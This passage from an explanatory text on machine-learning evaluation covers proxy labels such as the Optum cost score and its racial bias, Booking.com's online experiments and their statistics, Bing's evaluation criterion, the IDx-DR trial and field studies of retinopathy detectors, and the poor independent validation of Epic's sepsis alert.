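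Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on synthetic data that the 2019 researchers had released in place of private records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It left out race and other demographic facts, but also past spending, which is a fairly direct record of access to care. A team that has to use a cost label could use this method to reduce the harm, but it would have to choose which inputs to drop based on assumptions about need, which it cannot observe.

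### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the label. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and compared the top 3% of patients each model selected from the remaining third. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
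|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on the outcomes it was not trained to predict, so the models differed only moderately in overall performance. But the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the last row as in the first.

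The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same data, inputs and training process. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

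### Whose purpose counts

According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied publicly that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Optum calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, especially doctors' expertise. The enrolment figures count against Optum's argument, because doctors changed the Black share of enrolment by only about one percentage point. New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

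The first argument is correct for some decisions, because whether a label is right depends on the decision it is used for. An insurer that sets premiums or reserves needs to know what patients will cost, and a forecast of need would mislead it, because the second patient in the example really will cost $24,000. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that an actuarial model's predicted spending can inform pricing and reserves but may be the wrong basis for choosing who would benefit from more care.

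Total cost is a doubtful label even for a hospital that runs care management to control spending, and many hospitals have contracts that make them bear part of their patients' costs. These programmes generally increase spending on primary care and home help, and save money by preventing crises that lead to emergency treatment, so the hospital should care about avoidable costs. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and the Black share of the group was one and a half times as large. Even the patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2%. A hospital that wanted savings could have achieved more of them, and treated Black patients more fairly, by using avoidable costs as the label.

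Predicting chronic conditions instead of avoidable cost finds more illness and more Black patients, but gives up some of the possible savings. Data can show how large this trade-off is, but the hospital, its insurers, its patients and the regulators may disagree about whether it is worthwhile. If none of them discusses the label, the vendor chooses it for every hospital that buys the score.

### Testing a label before training

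The playbook recommends starting from the decision that the score will inform. The team writes down the ideal target, which is what it would most like to know when making that decision, and the actual target, which is the exact variable the model predicts. The actual target may not be obvious. In the playbook's worked example, a hospital's staff know only that their "risk engine" predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost.

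Next, the team draws a chart with patients ranked by score on the horizontal axis and a measure of the ideal target on the vertical axis, using a separate line for each group of patients. If the lines diverge, the same score corresponds to different levels of the ideal target in different groups. The team can run this test before training a model by ranking past patients by the label itself, because a perfect model would reproduce that ranking. Ranking the hospital's patients by their actual spending would have exposed the gap in illness between groups. The team can then draw the chart for each candidate label and see which one tracks need most closely in every group.

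This requires a measure of need that does not share the label's faults. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision systems before release, sets three conditions. The measure must not depend on the training label or the inputs used to build that label, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. If no available measure qualifies, the team should treat the audit as informative instead of issuing a pass or fail. Under the first condition, a model trained on counts of chronic illnesses must be checked against something else, such as blood tests.

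Even recommended measures need scrutiny. *RISED* lists triage severity as a qualifying measure, but the playbook criticises the severity index that nearly every American emergency department uses. The index depends partly on the resources a patient is likely to consume, which vary with race and insurance. At one medical centre, the playbook's team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the serious conditions they would not want to miss, then identified those conditions in the records. The index flagged these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

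A statistical test can supplement the charts once a team has a trial model. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts one that it ought not to be predicting. With Y₁ to Yₘ as the acceptable outcomes and Ỹ as the unacceptable one, the model passes if there is good evidence that

E[loss on Ỹ] > E[loss on Yⱼ] for every j

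where the loss measures prediction error after adjusting the scores to each outcome. In an admissions example, the model passed when gender was the unacceptable outcome but not when race was. For a care score, a team might use uncontrolled diabetes and emergency admission as the acceptable outcomes and high total spending as the unacceptable one. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it does not establish that the acceptable outcomes capture need.

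Teams can also test more directly whether a model serves its purpose. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target variables, describes a data scientist who built a model to pick out clinically relevant parts of medical records, then ran a field study to see whether its predictions saved clinicians time. The equivalent for care management would be a randomised comparison of enrolled and unenrolled patients. This would also test whether the sickest patients benefit most, an assumption that remains even if the label is changed.

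### When the better label is also a proxy

A count of chronic conditions measures need better than cost does, but a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients with poor access have more undiagnosed illness, the 2019 study understated the gap. The playbook describes an organisation that avoided a similar problem when it wanted to find patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on everyone would have treated untested patients as healthy, so the organisation trained its model only on patients with test results. It then applied the model to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk, which would help those patients and supply the missing labels.

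Much of the work on health labels in 2025 and 2026 concerns this weakness of diagnoses, and it has produced more methods than new audits of scores in use. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine the delay before a disease appears as a diagnosis code. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) addresses models that may learn when clinicians notice an illness instead of when the patient has it. It recommends that developers state which recorded event they treat as the moment of recognition, such as a first suspicion or the start of treatment, and repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives. It also recommends that reviewers judge each patient's state using only the records available at the time. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit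 Racial Biases*, propose a metric for finding bias in a dataset and comparing possible labels. The metric is based on learning curves, which track how a model improves with more data.

Predicting benefit directly may not avoid the problem. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that estimates how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income. A model that ranks people by years gained may give them lower priority because of those conditions.

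Cost is still used as a label. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) describes an attempt to make cost predictions more accurate and equitable across patient groups, especially for high-need patients, to address disparities in care. More equal accuracy may be useful for budgeting, but choosing whom to help by predicted cost would still leave the second patient in the example outside the programme, even with a perfectly accurate forecast of $24,000.

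## A hotel booking site: when a better model does not produce a better product

A travel website can find out within weeks whether a new model leads more visitors to book, whereas a school has to wait years to learn whether a dropout score helped anyone. Booking.com, an online travel agency, tests its models with online experiments that randomly assign real users to one of two versions of the product. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes what the company learned from about 150 models in use, including that a more accurate model did not reliably bring more business.

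The company had good reasons to use learned models. A visitor who types in a city and two dates reveals little, and families often leave out the number of children. Most people travel only once or twice a year and may want something different each time. The site also has far more hotels and reviews than anyone could look through. Models estimate whether a trip is a family holiday, summarise reviews and suggest destinations. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes the site as an adviser to the visitor, who makes the decision. The company judges the result by business measures such as cancellations, customer-service tickets and the conversion rate, which is the share of visitors who book. A single model has a narrower specified objective, such as predicting which hotel a visitor will click on.

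Projects that introduced machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects at the company. The weak relationship between accuracy and business results appeared when teams replaced a model that already worked with a more accurate one.

### Model gains and business gains

The study compared each new model with a current one that had already proved its value in an online experiment. The offline gain was the relative change in a score on stored data. The score was the AUC for models that sort cases into two classes and the mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. The mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The business gain was the relative change in a business measure when the company tried both models on visitors.

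Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the paper, reports 23 comparisons, with a correlation of −0.1 between the two gains. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relation. Bernardi and colleagues concluded that offline performance is "just a health check". With 23 points, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive link but not a modest one. Random error in the measured business gains would also pull the correlation towards zero. Since every baseline was a proven model, the result is weak evidence of what a really bad model would do to bookings.

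They offered four explanations. A product may have reached saturation, where greater accuracy can't bring in more business. Or the new model may affect too few people for an experiment to detect the gain. Motohashi's slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), give an example. The current model makes correct predictions for 80% of visitors. The new one corrects half of the mistakes but makes new ones for another 5% of visitors. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the models disagree on only 15% of visitors, so the other 85% see no change.

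The remaining explanations involve harm to the product. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. This increased clicks, the model's proxy, presumably because visitors wanted to compare the hotels. But fewer visitors booked because they had so many near-identical choices. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle people, which the researchers call the uncanny valley effect and illustrate with a model that recommends destinations.

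Each explanation calls for a different response. A team whose product is saturated should work on something else, one whose models rarely disagree needs a larger or better-designed experiment, and one that has over-optimised clicks needs a new target label. Bernardi and colleagues found that changing the problem often worked better than improving the model. For example, a model of how flexible a visitor is about dates could predict how many other dates the visitor is considering, or the probability that the visitor will change dates. The two versions need different training data. A team could also infer preferences from the text of guest reviews instead of from clicks.

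A more accurate model can also lose bookings by being slow. When the company deliberately delayed its pages, an increase of about 30% in response time lowered the conversion rate by about 0.5%. A new model that raised bookings by 0.5% but increased response time by 30% would therefore gain roughly nothing. To limit the delay, engineers keep copies of models on many servers, calculate common predictions in advance and prefer models with fewer parameters.

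### How an online experiment works

The site assigns each visitor at random to the current version (the control) or the new one (the treatment), and the visitor keeps that version on later visits. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody measured. If bookings differ between the groups by more than chance would normally produce, that is evidence that the change caused the difference.

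Before the experiment starts, the team chooses one main measure, called the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), and lists measures that must not get worse, often called guardrails. A complete success criterion might be "raise the conversion rate by at least 1%, without raising the cancellation rate by more than 2% or response time by more than 5%". Guardrails also need enough data, because a small experiment can find no significant rise in cancellations even when the true rise is 10%. The team should therefore check that the confidence interval excludes any harm larger than it would accept.

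Choosing the measures after an experiment would let a team find success in almost any data. If a change does nothing and the team checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lentze (2021), in *Experimentation @Booking.com 2.0*, therefore tells teams to choose every secondary measure beforehand, along with the direction they expect it to move.

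Even a well-chosen measure can improve for an unwanted reason. For example, a change can lower cancellations per visitor by discouraging people from booking. *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (2018) uses an experiment on cancellations to explain why the company cares more about how a change affected visitors than about its total effect.

Comparing two models takes some further design. Visitors for whom both models give the same answer add only noise, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend counting only those for whom the answers differ. To separate a model's usefulness from the delay it causes, they add a third group:

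| Group | Runs the model | Shows its output |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

Comparing B with A shows how much harm the delay does, and comparing C with B shows how much the output helps.

Most ideas fail such tests. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), the Booking.com engineer Jabez Eliezer Manuel said that fewer than a quarter of the company's 150,000 experiments succeeded. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve.

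### Why teams turn to faster measures

Suppose 4% of visitors book, and a team wants to detect a relative rise of 1%, from 4% to 4.04%. A common rule for the number of visitors needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the current rate and d is the absolute difference to detect. The rule comes from the size of chance variation. The difference between the rates in two groups of n visitors has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16. Here

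n = 16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.0004² = 3.84 million

The experiment needs about 7.7 million visitors in all. A site with 500,000 suitable visitors a day would reach that number on the sixteenth day. Lentze's rule that experiments run for full weeks would extend the experiment to three weeks.

The requirement rises steeply for small effects and falls for common events, as this table shows for an invented click rate of 40%.

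| Measure | Current rate | Relative rise to detect | Visitors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 4% | 1% | 3.84 million |
| Booking | 4% | 0.5% | 15.36 million |
| Click on a hotel | 40% | 1% | 240,000 |
| Click on a hotel | 40% | 3% | about 27,000 |

A team that measures clicks can finish a test in a day instead of three weeks, and can try many more ideas in a year. But the model that recommended near-identical hotels would have passed a test on clicks.

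Stopping early on the slower measure is no better, because it lowers the experiment's statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. Kohavi (2022), a specialist in online experiments, warns that results from low-power experiments are not trustworthy. If 25 ideas in 100 work and the rest do nothing, experiments with 80% power detect 20 of the good ideas, but an average of 1.9 useless ones also appear to succeed, so about 9% of the apparent successes are false. With 20% power, the experiments detect only 5 good ideas while the number of false successes stays the same, so the false share rises to 27%.

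Designing an experiment better saves more time than cutting it short. Suppose two models give different results for 15% of visitors, and the new one raises bookings among them by 1%. An experiment that counts everyone has to detect a rise of only 0.15%, which would take about 171 million visitors per group. Counting only the affected visitors takes 3.84 million of them per group, or 25.6 million passing through the site, provided they book at the same 4% rate. Ranked lists can also be compared by interleaving, which mixes the results of two models in one list and records which model's items people choose. *How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models* used interleaving to compare 114 pairs of product-search models by what customers bought.

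Automated research has made the shortage of visitors worse. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), AI agents developed recommender models, and over about 25 days 560 of 636 completed experiments beat the existing models offline. A gain of only 0.000001 in AUC was enough to count. If each of those 560 models needed its own group of 3.84 million visitors, testing them all would take more than two billion visitors. In one case, a ranking gain revealed that the business also needed accurate predicted probabilities. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot detect probabilities that are all too high.

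### A fault that looked like a success

A slow measure close to the business can also be a poor one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those standards.

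Poor results caused both rises. People who did not find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant by comparison. In the long run, users would leave for a competitor.

To find a better criterion, the team started from what people want from a search engine, which is to find an answer or finish a task quickly. It then split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

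queries/month = users/month × sessions/user × queries/session

A session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users cannot serve as a criterion, because the experiment's design fixes how many people are in each group. (If the group sizes differ much from the plan, there is probably a bug.) Queries per session should usually fall, because people find answers sooner with a good engine, but they also fall when people give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise because satisfied people come back, and the team made it a key component of Bing's OEC.

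Suppose each user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in all. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 produces 22 queries, an apparent gain of 10%. If users then have only 9 sessions a month, the total drops to 19.8, below the original 20. An experiment that ends before users start visiting less often will show only the gain.

Bing still counted revenue. *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes an OEC that weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. Bing also has an automatic alert for revenue that rises too much, which usually indicates a serious bug such as double billing. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* recounts a case in which a new layout for ad titles set off the alert, but the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, then worth over $100 million a year in the United States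 alone, without significant harm to the main user-experience measures.

A hotel site could not simply copy this criterion, because a traveller who books once a year cannot show dissatisfaction within weeks, as someone who searches the web every day can. The site might instead count bookings that guests neither cancel nor complain about. This measure is closer to the site's purpose, but it is not available until after the stay.

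### Checks between experiments

A model that worked during an experiment can fail later, when data sources break or travellers' habits change, so engineers also monitor models continuously. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) provides a checklist for this, based on experience at Google, with 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A test earns half a point if engineers run it by hand and a full point if it runs automatically. The system's final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good data tests cannot make up for poor monitoring.

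Inputs are the easiest to check. If a supplier starts sending room prices in cents instead of euros, a rule about plausible prices can raise an alarm before the model's errors reach many visitors. A less obvious fault is training/serving skew, where the code that prepares data for training calculates a feature differently from the code on the live site. Engineers can detect it by recording a sample of live inputs and comparing the results of both calculations. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found this test among the least used, although skew had caused production problems for many of them.

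A model's outputs can reveal faults before anyone knows the right answers. If a model gives a set of cases a 90% probability, about 90% of them should turn out positive. Engineers should check this separately for each important group. Breck and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%. One team they interviewed could not tell if its global service was performing badly in a single country.

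Engineers at Booking.com often learn late, or never, whether a model's prediction was right. For example, a model may predict whether a visitor who is still shopping will write a review, but the outcome may not be known for months. Engineers therefore look at a histogram of the model's predictions. A smooth histogram with two peaks suggests that the model separates the two classes well, while other shapes can point to a defect. This method often catches faults early, but a well-shaped histogram does not prove that the predictions are right.

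A model can also become outdated even when the code has no faults. Breck and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly performance falls with age by running a small online experiment with models of different ages. They also recommend testing a deliberately worsened model to see whether offline scores track business results. This would add to the 23 comparisons at Booking.com, which all started from successful models.

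Booking.com now has hundreds of machine-learning systems. Its published standard, *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025), has much in common with the 2017 checklist. It lists a minimum and a full requirement for most qualities. For monitoring, the minimum is to track the model's performance, and the full requirement adds changes in the inputs and other metrics. For effectiveness, the minimum is an online experiment, and the full requirement is to repeat it after six months. The standard is strictest for critical systems, such as those that bring in more than 1% of yearly revenue or that more than four teams or products depend on.

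### What online experiments miss

Repeating an experiment after six months shows whether a model still helps the people who visit then, but not whether the visitors in the first experiment were happy with their hotels or ever came back. To learn that, the company would have to keep some visitors on the old version and follow both groups for a year or more. Short tests can favour a product that pleases people at first and serves them badly later, as happened with a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. Running an experiment for longer may not help, because Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for several of Bing's key measures did not shrink with time.

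Experiments on ranking also usually assume that what happens to one group does not depend on what the other group sees, as *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* points out. This assumption can fail for hotels because they have a limited number of rooms. For example, suppose a town has 100 rooms that always fill up, with each group normally booking half. If a new model leads its group to book sooner, that group might get 55 rooms and the control group the other 45. The experiment would show a 22% advantage for the new model, but the town would still sell 100 rooms if the company gave that model to everyone. Assigning whole towns to one version or the other would avoid most of this error, but the result would be less precise because there are far fewer towns than visitors.

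*Setting and Measuring Goals* advises developers setting requirements to consider people who are affected by a product but never use it. If a model sends more visitors to holiday flats in a residential street, bookings and guest satisfaction may rise while the neighbours lose sleep. Comparing two groups of guests in an experiment cannot reveal this harm, because the neighbours are in neither group and guests from both groups stay in the same street. The company would have to make the neighbours' interests a separate requirement and measure them in another way, for instance by comparing noise complaints in streets where it promotes such flats with complaints in streets where it does not.

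## Two medical models: an eye-disease detector with thresholds set in advance and a sepsis alert tested after release

A travel site can show a new model to half its visitors and withdraw it if bookings fall. A medical model that misses a disease may cause irreversible harm, so there is a stronger case for deciding what counts as good enough before patients depend on it. The developers of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, did this before a trial in 2017. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals were already using the software company Epic's sepsis alert when the first independent test of it appeared in 2021.

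### What IDx-DR is for

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The IDx-DR software allows the examination to be done in a primary care office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without an expert checking the result.

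*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the eye-disease detector works. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are clear enough and prompts for new ones if they are not. Separate detectors, trained on more than a million image patches, then mark haemorrhages and other signs of the disease, and another model combines their outputs into a single result. As with falls, rules for recognising these signs would be hard to write by hand.

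The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system only to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. That threshold comes from a clinical decision. American guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with mild retinopathy or none, and an evaluation for treatment for anyone with more severe retinopathy or with swelling at the centre of the retina. The target label therefore matches the action that follows from it, unlike the cost label in the hospitals' risk score.

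### Fixing the thresholds before the trial

Lowering the detector's cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. As in an online experiment, a success criterion chosen after the results would prove little, so the IDx-DR team fixed the criterion, the software and the cutoff before the trial. A contractor held the locked system during the trial so that the company could not access it, and nobody analysed the data until the end.

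The success criterion used two figures for each measure.

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Level the team planned for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% |

To succeed, the trial had to provide strong evidence that both measures were above the levels in the first column. The higher figures determined how many people the team needed to enrol. For sensitivity, the plan called for at least 149 people with the disease. If the true sensitivity were 75%, chance would move the observed figure by a standard error of

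√(0.75 × 0.25 / 149) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

To rule out a true sensitivity of 75%, the team had to observe a sensitivity of roughly 82%, about two standard errors higher. A detector with a true sensitivity of 85% would reach that figure about 85% of the time, the power the team wanted. One with a true sensitivity of 80% would usually fall short.

Abràmoff and colleagues say that the thresholds reflected regulatory requirements and expected enrolment, and that they had discussed these thresholds with the FDA. They treat sensitivity as the safety measure because a missed patient may go untreated. A false alarm leads to a needless visit, but the specialist will find the mistake before treating anyone. They don't say they calculated the thresholds by weighing one error against the other. For comparison, they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients by eye had an average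 sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading standard.

### The trial

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care offices. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. These reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analysed, which made the test harder than if the readers and the software had used the same images.

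Of the 819 people with a complete result from both, 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7), so the trial met its criterion. The trial showed that the true sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%, because the confidence interval extends below 85%. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset.

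The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. Another 33 participants had photographs that the software could not use even after several attempts, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that refers such people does not miss those 10 cases. If it sends them home instead, the software finds only 173 of 208 cases, or 83%.

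The result also depends on the reference standard. According to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, in a Dutch study the sensitivity of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, ranged from 79% to 91% depending on how experts graded the images. The software also detects only what its stated use covers. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a "not detected" result. Those results were correct for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take one to mean that their eyes were healthy.

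### Unreadable photographs in Thailand

Google's detector for the same disease was used under different conditions in Thailand, which had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to Fudzilla. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which the system was supposed to give in ten minutes. In an earlier test on stored images from the national screening programme, described in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the detector found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was only slightly lower than theirs, though all 25,326 images in the test were gradable.

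In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics using the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as Fudzilla reported, often because the clinic was poorly lit. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* adds that slow connections delayed results and that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

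At first, the study's protocol referred everyone with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. This was medically cautious, but it meant a trip, a missed day of work and some anxiety for people who might have healthy eyes. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed the rule so that specialists first reviewed the image together with the patient's records. The domain assumption that clinics would produce clear photographs had been wrong, and the team changed the procedure rather than the model.

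A later study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients and reported an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, for reasons including retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* considered the study's evidence on feasibility and care delivery more valuable than its accuracy figures, but noted that important questions remained open, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to keep their referral appointments.

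### Monitoring in India

The largest published check on such a detector in use comes from southern India, where Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes results from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The researchers drew random samples roughly once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 and had three American ophthalmologists grade each image. Among gradable images, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the two most severe stages of retinopathy. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to referral, so no severe case went without one. The sample had 146 severe cases, so the true share left without a referral could still be as high as about 2%.

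The study kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. It also confirmed that the problem seen in Thailand persisted. The system classified 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Among patients over 60, the system classified 32.5% as ungradable.

In the study, the system graded 674 photographs as moderate or worse and rejected 947 as ungradable. If both groups were referred, ungradable photographs would account for about 58% of referrals, leaving aside those for retinal swelling alone. Some of these patients may need a specialist anyway, for example because a cataract clouds the image. But a hospital needs this figure to plan its staffing, and sensitivity and specificity measured only on gradable images don't include it.

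Brant and colleagues note that the company could relax the quality check for a particular institution, though this could reduce accuracy. Health services can also compare products under their own conditions before choosing one. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes how researchers in northern India invited five companies to have their software tested on photographs that a trained optometrist took with low-cost cameras. The researchers then installed one of the better-performing products at a community health centre.

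An accurate detector can save sight only if it is used. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients that recorded only 3,440 AI eye screenings from 2019 to 2023. IDx-DR was built to get more people's eyes examined, but its trial did not measure whether it would.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of a large share of American hospitals, built a model to warn staff of possible sepsis. It trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 throughout a hospital stay, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

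By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. That June, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. The sample was 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the researchers and the company had used different definitions of sepsis.

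| | Epic's development and reported results | Michigan validation |
|---|---|---|
| Who had sepsis | Patients whose hospital billed for it | Patients who met clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the federal disease-control agency |
| When it began | When a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics | When the patient met the criteria |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Even staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis that would begin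 within four hours, that number would have risen to 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Most of the 843 were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's defence that the model would probably have identified these 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is a substantial number for a condition this deadly, but it is only one patient for every 38 stays with an alert, and staff may start to ignore alerts if the other 37 add nothing.

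Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. Michigan's hospital had adopted this threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Epic's objection about tuning is stronger, because the study did not test a version adapted to Michigan's patients. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

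### Predicting what the doctor already knows

A sepsis alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor acts. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 a.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model takes these orders as inputs, and its score crosses the alert threshold at 10:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. A study that measures from noon will record a correct warning 100 minutes early, although the alert came 20 minutes after the doctor ordered antibiotics.

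*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected Epic's original model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

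| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last row is no better than chance, since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis and random alerts would also have had a precision of about 5%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the result to a coin toss and suggested that the model was "cribbing" doctors' suspicions.

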